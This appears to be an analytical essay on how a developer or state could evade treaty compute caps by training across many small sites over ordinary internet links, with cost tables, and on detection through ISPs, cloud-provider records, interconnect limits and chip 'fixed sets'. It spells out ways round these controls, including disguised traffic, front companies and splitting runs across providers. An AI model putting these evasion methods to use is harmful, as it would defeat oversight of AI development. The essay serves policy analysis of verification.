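The number of broadband customers is large. The United States has 117.4 million households with broadband, not counting businesses, according to a Census Bureau figure quoted in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* (2025). China's three state-owned operators had about 697 million fixed-broadband customers in late 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *China’s telecom industry rapid growth in 2025 eludes Nokia and Ericsson*.

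An authority could cap everyone's internet speed without auditing customers, because providers set the speed of each line and there are far fewer providers than customers. Three companies cover most of China. In Ookla's American data for newer Wi-Fi equipment, 689 small providers account for about a quarter of the tests, and a handful of large ones account for the rest. A regulator could write to every provider and check compliance with the speed tests Ookla already runs.

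A rule that allows only some customers to have fast lines is hard to audit, because someone has to check who qualifies and evaders will apply. A uniform cap on connection speed would be easy to administer, so the objection to it has to be the harm it does to customers who aren't evading the compute cap. Rahman does not separate these two cases.

### A cap low enough to matter

That harm would be large. At 100 Mbps in both directions, evasion costs three times as much as a single cluster, which Rahman does not consider a serious obstacle. Raising the cost to 12 times would take a cap of around 30 Mbps. According to TelecomLead, the US federal minimum for broadband is 100 Mbps down and 20 Mbps up. In the second half of 2025, 45 states and the District of Columbia delivered those speeds to at least 60 percent of users, up from 38 states half a year earlier. A 30 Mbps cap would put the whole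 country below the download standard, and a 10 Mbps cap would put it below the upload standard as well.

The cap would have to cover businesses too, because a node fits in an office as easily as in a house. Universities, hospitals and video studios would all need exemptions, and an evader might get a fast line by setting up a company that qualifies for one. Rahman calls restrictions on this scale "an extreme, politically unpalatable measure", which seems right, at least for a cap that limits speed in both directions.

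### Capping uploads alone

A cap on uploads would hurt ordinary users much less. The average American cable household used 711 gigabytes a month in the second quarter of 2026, of which only 58 were uploads, according to OpenVault. The median upload speed was about 23 Mbps in early 2022, so a limit of 20 Mbps would return the typical household to roughly that level.

Slow uploads would hinder an evader more, though perhaps not enough. In Rahman's table, an average American line is equivalent to a steady 100 Mbps line although it uploads at only 57 Mbps, apparently because the simulator adds the time to send an update to the time to receive one, so the fast download makes up for the slow upload. By that calculation, a line with 300 Mbps down and 20 up would be equivalent to about 37 Mbps each way, and the run would cost somewhere between $34 million and $119 million. With 10 Mbps up, the line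 would be equivalent to about 19 Mbps each way, and the cost would exceed $119 million.

A monthly limit on upload volume, which Rahman does not discuss, looks better still. Suppose providers allowed each customer to upload one terabyte a month at any speed. That is 17 times what the average cable household uploads, so very few people would notice. A node that has to upload all day would be limited to an average of 3 Mbps. One compressed update for a model with 160 billion parameters is about 4.4 gigabytes, so the node could send one roughly every three hours. With the hardware and batch sizes assumed earlier, it would take about 470 training steps between exchanges instead of 30.

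Such a quota would not stop the run, since DiLoCo has worked with about that many steps between exchanges. It would probably make training across dozens of nodes much less efficient, though nobody has measured this effect with large models.

Companies that host websites, back up their files or produce video send terabytes every month, so they would need a higher quota or no quota. The authority would again have to decide which customers deserve a fast line. It would also have to stop customers from signing up for several lines at once.

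Some evidence suggests that providers can enforce such limits. In 2024 a post on catcat.blog described a crackdown by Chinese operators on customers who uploaded heavily, some of whom were apparently earning money by letting other companies distribute content over their home connections. The blogger's own lines had slowed drastically or stopped working. This is one person's account, supported by screenshots of a notice that no official had confirmed, but it describes nothing technically surprising.

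Upload traffic per American cable household grew by 19% in a year, and growth sped up for the third year in a row. OpenVault attributes this to cloud storage, always-on devices such as security cameras, and AI tools. Cable companies have been rebuilding their networks to meet the demand. An upload limit that would go unnoticed in 2026 might be a nuisance by 2030, and the authority would face constant pressure to raise it.

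### Restricting only the places that hold AI chips

The obvious way to spare ordinary users is to limit connection speeds only at premises with AI chips. A household with no H100s would keep its fiber connection, but a small laboratory with eight would have to accept a slow line or move its chips to a declared facility.

An authority can slow the connection to an undeclared site only if it knows where the chips are. If it knows that, it has little need to slow the connection, because it can inspect the site or require its owner to register. A hidden run would use the small sites that the draft agreement leaves unregistered.

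The restriction could still be modestly useful at small legal sites that a chip registry had already located. A slow connection could be a condition of keeping chips there. The owners could keep using the chips for local work, but their machines would be harder to recruit into someone else's training run. The restriction would not affect evaders who had kept their chips out of the registry.

Another proposal puts the restriction in the chip, so that it would apply wherever the chip goes. Rahman describes a planned feature called "fixed set", which would allow high-bandwidth communication only among a group of chips approved by the authority. Rahman says it would directly block the traffic between nodes that DiLoCo depends on. That claim seems too strong if the feature limits only fast links, since this traffic needs about 50 Mbps and can leave the building through an ordinary network port.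 Restricting all outside communication would work better, but it would make the chips useless for many legitimate purposes. Today's chips do not have the feature in either form, and Rahman expects that many of them could never receive it.

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) suggest another selective control, in which export rules would focus more on the networking equipment inside a node and the speed of its memory. This would make each node less useful, but it would not restrict the connections between nodes, which low-communication training has made easy to provide.

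### Licensing only very fast links

An authority could require a license for any line faster than 25 Gbit/s, the link speed mentioned in the draft agreement's definition of a cluster. This would affect few homes or offices, but it wouldn't affect an evader either, because the evader's nodes need only about 1/500 of that speed. At 1 Gbit/s, the hardware in Rahman's table costs only about 30% more than a single cluster, so a faster line would save the evader very little.

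Lowering the threshold does not help much. To inconvenience an evader, the license would have to cover lines that upload at well under 100 Mbps, and half of AT&T's fiber customers have more than 300 Mbps. Tens of millions of households would need a license for a service they already have.

MIRI had strong reason to look for a better speed threshold, since its draft agreement depends on catching these runs. But when Rahman's research exposed the weakness, MIRI kept the 25 Gbit/s figure and extended the registration rule to clusters with a lot of memory. That change affects what an evader can do at each site, regardless of the connection.

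### Companies, states and the ratings

Rahman rates how well each countermeasure would work if a government put it in place. Bandwidth caps are rated "high" against non-state evaders and "low" against states. Their burden on everyone else is rated "extreme", the worst rating for any measure on the list, and Rahman does not recommend them.

The "high" rating is consistent with the claim that the measure is infeasible, because the rating assumes the cap is already in force, while the claim is about the difficulty of putting it in force. The rating is harder to reconcile with Rahman's remark that DiLoCo would still work on slower lines. If it works well enough on them, the rating is too high.

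Rahman does not explain the difference between companies and states, but it probably arises because a company has to buy its connection from a provider that must obey the cap. A government writes the rules for its own providers, and in some countries owns them. It can exempt its own sites or connect them with fiber it has laid or taken over. A lot of suitable fiber already exists. Kryś and colleagues note that cloud companies could use the large amount of idle "dark" fiber in the United States to link distant data centers, and Rahman cites a design by Epoch AI researchers that joins 23 large sites with 4,800 kilometers of cable.

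This is a serious gap in a treaty, because the states that would have to impose the caps are also the evaders the other parties worry about most. An American inspector could use speed tests to confirm that Chinese households had slow connections, but would find it much harder to discover that a few dozen addresses had secretly received fast ones. Thirty-four such addresses would be enough for a 10^25 FLOP run.

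### What an internet provider can see

If the authority cannot deny fast connections, it might still monitor them. An internet provider can see how much data a customer sends, when, and to which addresses. It cannot read the contents, because nearly all internet traffic is now encrypted, so any method of detecting training has to work from that information alone.

Rahman thinks a node's traffic would reveal little, because it is under 40 Mbps and the average American line can carry more than that in both directions. But households use only a small fraction of what their lines can carry. Forty megabits per second, sustained for a month, comes to 13 terabytes, while the average cable household uses 0.7 terabytes a month. If half of the node's traffic were uploads, it would upload about 110 times as much as the average household. A node that uploaded a tenth of that amount would still be far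 above the average.

Only 0.23% of cable customers use more than 5 terabytes a month, according to OpenVault. If the same share held for all 117.4 million American broadband households, about 270,000 would exceed that. That is too many to visit but far fewer than Rahman has in mind, and an authority could shorten the list by looking at uploads alone or at electricity use. The group is growing by about a third each year, so the test will become less useful. It also works only for home lines, because heavy, steady traffic is normal on a business connection and a rented office is a natural place for a node.

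Rahman adds that an evader can disguise traffic patterns without slowing the training, and Kryś and colleagues also expect masking to be possible. Rahman therefore rates monitoring by internet providers "very low" against both companies and states, but says more research is needed before ruling it out.

The research would have to produce an extremely accurate test. A method that wrongly flagged 5% of lines would flag almost six million American households. There would be only dozens or hundreds of real nodes, so nearly every alarm would be false even if the error rate were a hundred times lower. An authority could use such a test to support other evidence about a particular address, but not to search a whole country.

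### What a cloud provider can see

Cloud companies are in a much better position. An evader who rents chips has to use somebody's data center, and the owner of that data center has records that no internet provider has. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and reviewed the privacy policies of several. They found that providers commonly hold:

- the customer's name, payment details and IP addresses;
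- the number and type of chips rented and the hours of use, which are the basis of the bill and very hard for a customer to falsify;
- power consumption and traffic between servers, which providers track to keep the machines healthy;
- the amount of data entering and leaving the cluster, which providers meter and sometimes charge for.

Providers do not normally look at a customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues argue that providers do not need to, because other records are probably enough to estimate how much computation a customer used and whether it was for training or inference.

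Several research groups have tried classifying work from such records. The best-known data set, collected at MIT, covers more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips, and a classifier trained on it could tell ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Other groups have had similar success using only power consumption. Heim and colleagues are cautious about these results because the groups mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, with more uniform software than real customers use. An error rate of 5% could also be too high when each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

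A distributed run would also be harder to detect. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to keep tens of thousands of chips in steady use, show recognizable patterns of communication between servers, and exchange little traffic with the internet. A single node of a distributed run has 16 chips and sends large updates over the internet many times a day, so a detector built around those features would miss it. Providers could build a better detector by running low-communication training on their own machines and recording what it looks like, which is close to what Heim and colleagues recommend for ordinary training.

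### Splitting a run among cloud providers

Kryś and colleagues describe a way to evade compute thresholds that they call compute structuring. Most regulations with these thresholds apply to a single training run, so a developer could divide the run into smaller jobs and place them with different cloud companies at the same time. Bank customers do something similar, also called structuring, when they break a large transaction into small ones to avoid triggering an automatic report.

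Each provider would then see a small customer placing an ordinary order. Low-communication methods make the scheme practical because the jobs no longer need a fast link between them.

The jobs do have to communicate, however, and here a cloud provider has an advantage over an internet provider. It can see that a group of rented AI chips regularly exchanges large amounts of data with outside addresses, and it knows who is paying. Kryś and colleagues think that providers might detect structuring from the volume of this traffic and the addresses at the other end, but that this will be difficult unless providers share information. One provider alone sees its customer's chips exchanging data with a competitor's data center, which could have many explanations. If the two providers compared records, they would find a second group of AI chips at the other end, busy during the same weeks.

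Heim and colleagues propose sharing of this kind, with safeguards for privacy. Providers would report a customer to the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Cloud companies already exchange information with other firms to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk. Providers would record both a customer's total computation and its speed, to catch someone who trains a model in stages and switches providers before reaching the threshold. Recording speed does not help when a job runs on several providers in parallel, because each sees only part of the speed. The authority then has to establish that the accounts belong to the same customer.

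Keeping fast connections from undeclared sites depends on identity checks, and a determined evader can use front companies. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks, which investigate the real owners behind their riskier customers. Such checks are practical for the few customers who rent tens of thousands of chips, which is the case they had in mind. Orders for sixteen chips are much more common, and an authority that wanted to scrutinize those customers as closely would have to investigate far more laboratories and startups.

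Enforcement is even harder across borders, because a provider in a country outside the scheme has no duty to share anything, and customers who want to avoid attention will go there. Sharing data is legally difficult even between allies. The European Court of Justice has twice struck down agreements that allowed personal data to flow from the EU to the United States. Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with the risk.

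In a strict regime like the draft agreement, much of this would be easier, because every large cloud data center would be a declared facility and inspectors could demand its records. They would learn about rented chips and the outside addresses those chips exchanged data with. To avoid this, an evader would have to own the chips, keep them somewhere else, and pay for all of the hardware up front.

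## What it costs to train a large model across many small sites

Even if an evader can get an ordinary internet connection at every site, copies of a model that train apart learn less from each operation than a single copy in one cluster, and a small site has room only for a small model. Rahman built a simulator to estimate these effects. It extrapolates from published experiments to larger runs, and anyone can run it online with different assumptions.

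In the main scenario, each node has a 100 Mbps connection and at most 16 H100-equivalents, the draft agreement's limit. Signals take a tenth of a second to travel between nodes, which hardly matters when an update takes minutes to send. The run can last up to two years. It covers only pretraining, because later training is easier to spread over many sites.

### How the simulator counts compute

The simulator begins with the operations the chips perform, 6 × N × D, and discounts them twice:

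local-equivalent compute = operations performed × η

quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × χ

Local-equivalent compute is what a single cluster would need to train a model of the same size equally well. Quality-adjusted compute is what a single cluster would need if it could also choose the best model size. Both factors lie between 0 and 1, and η is itself a product:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

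- η_H is the penalty for infrequent exchange. It equals 1 − α × log10(H), where H is the number of local steps and α shrinks as models grow. At 250 billion parameters α is about 0.05, so 50 local steps leave 91% of the compute.
- η_comp is the penalty for compressing updates. Rahman sets it at 0.99 for 150-fold compression, on the strength of the Covenant-72B run.
- η_rep is the penalty for copies that diverge. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15.
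- η_act is the penalty for compressing activations when two or more nodes share one copy of the model. It equals 1 when every node holds a whole copy.

In most of the runs Rahman modeled, diverging copies of the model cause most of the penalty from training across many sites, because the average of two good solutions can be worse than either.

The other factor, χ, comes from the "Chinchilla" scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. The law gives the best balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on for any amount of compute. Rahman's figures imply a balance of about 25 tokens per parameter. A model with 160 billion parameters reaches that ratio after about 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Further training still improves the model, but a larger model would have made better use of the same compute.

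### One run worked through

The cheapest arrangement Rahman found for a 10^25 FLOP training run has 34 nodes with 544 chips in total. Each node holds a full copy of the 160-billion-parameter model and takes 19 local steps between exchanges.

1. Over 740 days, at the 40% of full speed that Rahman's figures imply, the chips perform about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That takes the model through 29 trillion tokens.
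2. Infrequent exchange leaves about 94% of this, and compression leaves 99%. Since η for this run is 0.37, diverging copies must leave only about 40%. The local-equivalent compute is 1.0 × 10^25.
3. The best amount of text for a model of this size would be about 4 trillion tokens, so the run uses seven times too much. For this, χ is 0.625, and the quality-adjusted compute is 6.4 × 10^24.

The evader therefore gets the benefit of less than a quarter of the operations the chips perform.

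The hardware for the split run costs $30.7 million, excluding electricity, premises and staff. A single cluster costs about $1 million for every 10^24 FLOP, so it could perform 10^25 FLOP for about $10 million, a third as much. After accounting for χ, a single cluster could match the finished model's quality for about $6.4 million, which makes the split run nearly five times as expensive.

### The price of each threshold

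The table gives Rahman's cheapest arrangement for each of seven targets, measured in local-equivalent compute. The operations performed and the single-cluster costs are calculated from Rahman's other figures.

| Target (FLOP) | Nodes | Operations performed | Quality-adjusted compute | Hardware cost | Single-cluster cost for the same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million | $1.3 million |
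| DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 × 10^24 | 7 | 5.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $6.3 million | $3.3 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $30.7 million | $6.4 million |
| GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | 101 | 8.2 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 | $91.3 million | $7.8 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million | $12 million |
| GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25 | 2,880 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^25 | $2.3 billion | $19 million |
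| 10^26 | 4,706 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion | $21 million |

Rahman concludes that it would cost an evader $1.6 million to break the draft agreement's ban, $31 million to exceed the EU AI Act's threshold and $3.8 billion to exceed California's. The last two figures are hypothetical because the EU and California laws have no registration rule for small clusters, so a developer who wanted to ignore them today would have no reason to split a run into 16-chip pieces. The figures predate the memory limit that MIRI added to the draft agreement, which would raise some of them.

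At the lowest threshold, splitting the run adds almost nothing to its cost, because two nodes are enough, the copies of the model hardly diverge, and the model is close to the right size for the compute used to train it.

Raising the target from 10^25 FLOP to GPT-4's level triples the evader's hardware cost but increases quality-adjusted compute by only about a fifth. For $3.8 billion, the evader gets the equivalent of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used for GPT-4, a model from 2023. That is about a fiftieth of David Sacks's figure for today's leading models. So Rahman's table does not support the paper's claim that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models", unless the evader also has much better training methods than everyone else.

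The main obstacle is the size of the model. A balanced run of 10^26 FLOP would train a model with about 800 billion parameters, but Rahman's cheapest arrangement trains one with only 180 billion, even with the model split between pairs of nodes. The evader therefore has to train an undersized model on about 51 times the ideal amount of text.

Rahman thinks that quality-adjusted compute is too harsh a measure when the excess is modest. Developers often overtrain a smaller model on purpose because it is cheaper to run and they will run it many times. That is a good reason to disregard an excess of 1.4 times, as in the DeepSeek-V3 row, and perhaps one of seven times, but it is hard to see why anyone would choose an excess of 51 times.

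The $3.8 billion figure is also less solid than the ones below it. At 40% of full speed, 4,706 nodes could perform about 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP in two years, 15 times the table's figure. The chips probably spend most of the time waiting, as in the 10 Mbps case, because this run also splits each copy of the model between two nodes. A better way to split models could therefore make the run much cheaper. The run could also go worse than Rahman expects. On the cautious estimate for groups of eight nodes, a run with 2,000 nodes would lose about half of its quality-adjusted compute.

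### Breaking a cap is cheaper than benefiting from it

A cap applies to every operation, whether or not it improves the model, so an evader would cross the thresholds much sooner than Rahman's headline figures imply. Thirteen nodes, costing about $12 million, would perform 10^25 FLOP within two years. About 124 nodes would perform 10^26 in the same period and cost around $110 million, a small fraction of $3.8 billion.

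The resulting model would be much worse than one trained with 10^26 FLOP in a single cluster. In the simulator, the 101 nodes in the GPT-4 row produce a model equivalent to one trained with 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP in a single cluster, and 23 more nodes would add little. At high thresholds, breaking the law therefore costs much less than obtaining the capability the law is meant to control, but at 10^24 FLOP the two costs are nearly the same.

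The second cost matters more to a regulator worried about dangerous models. It gives a cap of 10^26 some protection even if nobody finds the small sites, but it gives a cap of 10^24 almost none.

### Two years and plenty of text

The two-year limit comes from a formula by Epoch AI researchers for the longest training run that makes sense:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H, g_S and g_I are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. If all three are growing quickly, a developer who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake one who started earlier. At current rates the limit is about 4.5 months. Rahman assumes that under the draft agreement hardware would improve by 6% a year, software by 50% and spending by 3%, which gives a limit of 740 days.

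The costs in the table therefore depend on the treaty slowing progress everywhere. If a single country imposed a cap while the rest of the world carried on, a two-year run would be obsolete before it finished. To finish in 4.5 months, an evader would need more than five times as many nodes, plus extra nodes to make up for the larger number of diverging copies.

An evader who fears discovery also has a reason to hurry. Rahman writes that even six-month runs exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins. For the draft agreement's ban, this is true of the larger arrangements but not the cheapest ones. In six months, the two nodes in the first row would perform about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Reaching a local-equivalent 10^24 FLOP in that time would take roughly nine nodes and $8 million, which is five times the headline cost but still affordable for a small company.

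A shortage of training text is another reason why evasion is harder at high thresholds. Rahman assumes that the evader never runs out of good text, but says that the largest runs would need tens of trillions of tokens, more than developers have so far collected from the open web. The table implies that the run at 10^26 would use about 235 trillion tokens, 16 times as many as DeepSeek-V3, while the run at 10^24 needs only about 3 trillion. At 10^26, the evader would have to repeat the same text many times, which teaches a model less each time, and χ does not account for this.

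Rahman also assumes that every node finishes its work at the same moment, but in practice machines fail. While training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta had about one hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of chip time. At that rate, the 34-node run would have a failure every four days and the 4,706-node run about 36 a day, spread across thousands of sites. Methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo would keep the run going, but people would still have to fix the machines, and the hardware cost does not include their labor.

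### New evidence on diverging copies

Rahman's penalties come from experiments with at most 16 copies, which already gave better results than the simulator assumes. Charles and colleagues measured a 1.1% rise in loss with eight copies of their 2.4-billion-parameter model. By their scaling formula, that is equivalent to losing about a fifth of the compute. Rahman's seven-node run, with a much larger model, loses about 40% of its compute to all penalties combined and about 35% to diverging copies alone.

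Part of the difference may come from how each side converts loss into compute. The conversion is rough, and the same gap in loss probably represents more compute for a large model, because each further improvement is harder to get. Rahman warns that the scaling law behind χ was fitted to runs of at most 6 × 10^23 FLOP and that the error could go in either direction, but adds that this does not affect the hardware costs. That seems too confident, because experiments measure the harm from extra copies as a rise in loss, which must be converted into FLOP before it can enter η.

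More recent experiments use many more copies, though with much smaller models. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, trained a 178-million-parameter model on the same total amount of text with up to 128 copies. With 128 copies, ordinary DiLoCo ended with a loss 16.5% higher than standard data-parallel training. They then changed how they combined the copies' updates. A few directions of change tend to dominate the update to each layer, and giving all directions equal strength before applying the update cut the gap to 9.7%. For a 512-million-parameter model with 64 copies, the same method cut the gap from 8.7% to 3.2%.

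A second group, with some of the same members, changed the optimizer, the rule each copy uses to turn gradients into changes to its parameters. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, compared several optimizers on a 512-million-parameter model with 30 local steps between exchanges:

| Optimizer | Loss with data-parallel training | Loss with 96 copies | Increase |
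|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW (the usual choice) | 2.646 | 2.958 | 12% |
| Muon | 2.586 | 2.787 | 7.7% |
| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.676 | 4.4% |
| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.663 | 2.1% |

By the scaling formula from Charles and colleagues, closing the AdamW gap would take about ten times the compute, and closing the SPlus gap would take about one and a half times. The SPlus figure is a little low because SPlus is not the best optimizer for a single cluster. To match the best single-cluster result in the table, SPlus with 96 copies needs about 2.2 times the compute, so about 45% of its compute is effective, compared with 26% in Rahman's 101-node run. If a 160-billion-parameter model matched this small model's 45%, the evader could reach the GPT-4 target with about 58 nodes instead of 101.

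Most optimizers rescale a gradient before applying it, and rescaling many noisy gradients and then averaging them gives a different result from averaging first. Ordinary optimizers therefore do harm even when the copies exchange updates after every step. SOAP and SPlus do better because they even out the noise so that no single direction dominates the average. In a test with a 178-million-parameter model and 64 copies, AdamW ended with a loss of 3.157 when the copies exchanged updates at every step and 3.208 when they did so every 30 steps, against 2.880 for data-parallel training. Most of the damage came from having many copies, so using a fast connection only to exchange updates more often would have helped little.

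The simulator gives the time between exchanges more weight than Belilovsky and colleagues do. In Rahman's runs at higher speeds, 16 copies that exchange every two steps keep 82% of their compute, while 23 copies that exchange every seven steps keep 54%. If Belilovsky and colleagues are right, connection speed matters less to an evader than these figures suggest.

These results may not carry over to an evader using small nodes on household lines. Such an evader would have to compress its updates 100-fold. Neither team came close to that, and Horoi and colleagues list strong compression as something still to test. SOAP also uses more memory than AdamW, and small nodes have little memory. On the other hand, both teams divided a fixed batch among the copies, so each of the 96 copies saw only about 21,000 tokens per step. A node in the Covenant run saw 393,000, which would make its gradients much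 less noisy.

The experiments suggest that Rahman's cost estimates are too high for runs with a few dozen to a few hundred nodes. Better optimizers would raise the useful share of the compute but would not let a node hold a larger model, so the penalty for overtraining would remain. Charles and colleagues found that overtraining a model by up to 16 times did not change DiLoCo's performance relative to data-parallel training, at least with up to four copies. The overtraining penalty therefore seems to be separate from the loss of useful compute, as the simulator assumes.

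### Who could gather the chips

An evader needs only a small share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that there were about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The 10^25 run uses 544 chips, or about one in 29,000, and the 10^26 run uses about one in 200. Whether an evader could bring that many together without the authority noticing depends on whether the evader is a group of volunteers, a company or a state.

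Most of the large models trained over the internet came from networks that recruit participants. Kryś and colleagues call this decentralized training, as distinct from distributed training, which a single developer runs. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of what xAI had used for Grok 4. If these runs had kept growing 20-fold a year while leading models grew about fivefold, they would have caught up in five and a half years.

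Decentralized projects have not kept up their earlier pace so far. Covenant-72B, still the largest decentralized training run as of July 2026, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within the range Epoch AI had already given. On the old trend, a run of around 10^25 FLOP would have been due by the end of 2026. Meanwhile, the training compute of the leading models has grown, and closing the gap to Sacks's figure would again take about five and a half years even if decentralized projects returned to their earlier pace.

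The networks may also have less computing power than Epoch AI estimated. It put Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about a 300th of the computing power of the largest data centers at the time. At that speed, training Covenant-72B would have taken six days. The step times that Lidin and colleagues report, with an average of 17 nodes at work, imply about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is closer to a 4,000th of the largest data centers' computing power.

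Epoch AI used two earlier projects to judge how large a network could become:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. In 100 days that would come to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. But with the sixfold penalty that Epoch AI expects at 10,000 nodes, the result would be worth only about as much as the DeepSeek-V3 run.
- The machines that run the Bitcoin network are worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data center that could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. This is a comparison of money only, since Bitcoin machines cannot train models, and it assumes that all the chips are in one place.

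Epoch AI concluded that decentralized training networks could grow by 30 to 3,000 times but would probably not catch up with leading developers this decade. Bitcoin shows that people will buy expensive hardware for a shared network if it pays them. Covenant-72B also rewarded participants through a blockchain, but participation fell below expectations in the middle of the run, and the developers had to lengthen the schedule.

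A public network is a poor way to evade a cap in secret because anyone can join it, including an inspector. Participants in the Covenant run uploaded their updates to storage operated by a single company, Cloudflare, at locations that every other participant could see. Each node needed eight B200 chips, or about 18 H100-equivalents by Rahman's figures for that generation of hardware, so every node would have had to register under the draft agreement.

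The models have not been alarmingly good either. In his newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026), Jack Clark wrote that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it was a bit old-fashioned by 2026. Still, a public network could soon cross the threshold for the draft agreement's ban. If its participants were in many countries, it would be much easier to find than to shut down.

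A large AI company could pay for any run in the upper half of the table. Epoch AI expects leading companies to avoid training over the internet because they can build more efficient data centers. These companies are interested in linking a few very large sites, which nobody could hide. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the example of a ten-gigawatt network that could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, roughly 100 times the compute of Grok 4.

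Epoch AI's forecast holds only as long as companies may build and use such data centers freely. Under a strict cap, they would have to obey or pay several times more for a worse model. Rahman likewise argues that the extra cost is unattractive now, but that developers might accept it if regulation became the bottleneck. The evader could then be a company with money, experienced engineers and existing stocks of chips. Such a company would still have to keep the purchase and the staff secret, and it could not easily sell a model whose existence would prove that it had broken the law.

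A government has the money to train a model across many small sites, and because it can order its own agencies to ignore the training, it has less need to limit each node to 16 chips. Rahman notes that costs rise much more slowly when nodes are larger, since there are fewer copies of the model to diverge and each node can hold a larger model.

At the simulator's speeds, one site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in two years. Two such sites would reach 10^26 FLOP with roughly $100 million in hardware, compared with $3.8 billion for thousands of small sites. The model would lose little quality because there would be only two copies. The sites would need a connection of a few Gbit/s, which a government can provide. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether intelligence services could find sites of that size. For a state, the cost of evading a high cap depends mostly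 on how large a site it can hide from other countries.

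## Limiting bandwidth inside declared facilities

As well as dealing with hidden chips, an authority has to make sure that nobody trains a forbidden model in declared facilities, where most AI chips would be. Inspectors could read the code the chips run, but few companies or governments would let outsiders see their models and their customers' data. An interconnect limit doesn't require that access. The authority caps the bandwidth between pods at a level that lets them answer users' requests but makes it very slow to train one model across many pods.

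### Why inspectors can do what internet regulators cannot

In a declared facility, the authority knows where the chips are, and a bandwidth cap affects only the operator. Inspectors can count the cables, install network equipment they trust, and leave cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with the equipment. A cap on household broadband would slow everyone's connection in order to hinder a few dozen addresses that the authority cannot identify.

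The cap also interferes less with serving users than with training. A pod that answers requests takes in and sends out text, and it needs nothing from the pods serving other users. Pods that train a model together have to exchange updates with a value for every parameter. AI companies already cap some of their own traffic for security. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) points out that Anthropic limits outgoing bandwidth, which makes it slower to steal a model.

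### Fixed sets

The idea goes back to the "fixed set", which Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed in 2024. This chip feature would allow fast links only within an approved group of chips. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between chips, which could reveal to an inspector which chips work together and limit how many can. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) lists fixed sets among the conditions that the United States could attach to chip sales.

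The owner of such a chip could try to tamper with it, and O'Gara and colleagues say the protections would have to withstand well-resourced attackers, possibly including states. The design also has to suit many ways of wiring a data center.

Scher and Thiergart (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024) proposed limiting bandwidth in the network equipment instead of the chip, so that the limit would work with existing chips. Each pod would connect to the rest of the data center through a device with a physical switch between about 1 Mbps and a normal speed such as 400 Gbps. They thought this could be ready in less than two years. The method requires regular access to the building, and an operator could undo it by replacing the equipment, so a country that left the treaty could soon be training again.

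One proposal is to use pods of about 128 chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it does not fit in the 640 gigabytes of memory on a server with eight H100s. Roughly ten chips are enough to run a model of this size, but a larger pod answers requests more efficiently. Meta used groups of 128 H100s for most of the model's pretraining.

Each pod might need a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Without one, a hidden wireless device with the speed of a 5G phone, around 500 Mbps, could be enough to connect the pod to a distributed run.

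### How far apart training and inference are

Scher and Thiergart set the limit by comparing what the same 128-chip pod needs for each kind of work.

1. In ordinary data-parallel training of Llama 3.1 405B, the pod sends and receives about 812 GB of gradients at every step. A step takes 6.2 seconds, so the pod needs 131 GB/s in each direction.
2. In inference, 16 chips can read about 5,000 tokens per second, so 128 chips can read 40,000. Seventeen bits are enough to identify any of the model's 128,000 possible tokens. The pod therefore needs 85 KB/s. Writing answers is slower and takes about 17 KB/s.
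3. The gap between the two is a factor of 1.5 million.
4. An evader would use low-communication training. Scher and Thiergart assume that this makes exchanges 100 times rarer and each one 100 times smaller. The pod then moves 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s, which is about 150 times what inference needs.
5. A limit of 125 KB/s, or 1 Mbps, leaves inference some room and makes this kind of training about 100 times slower.

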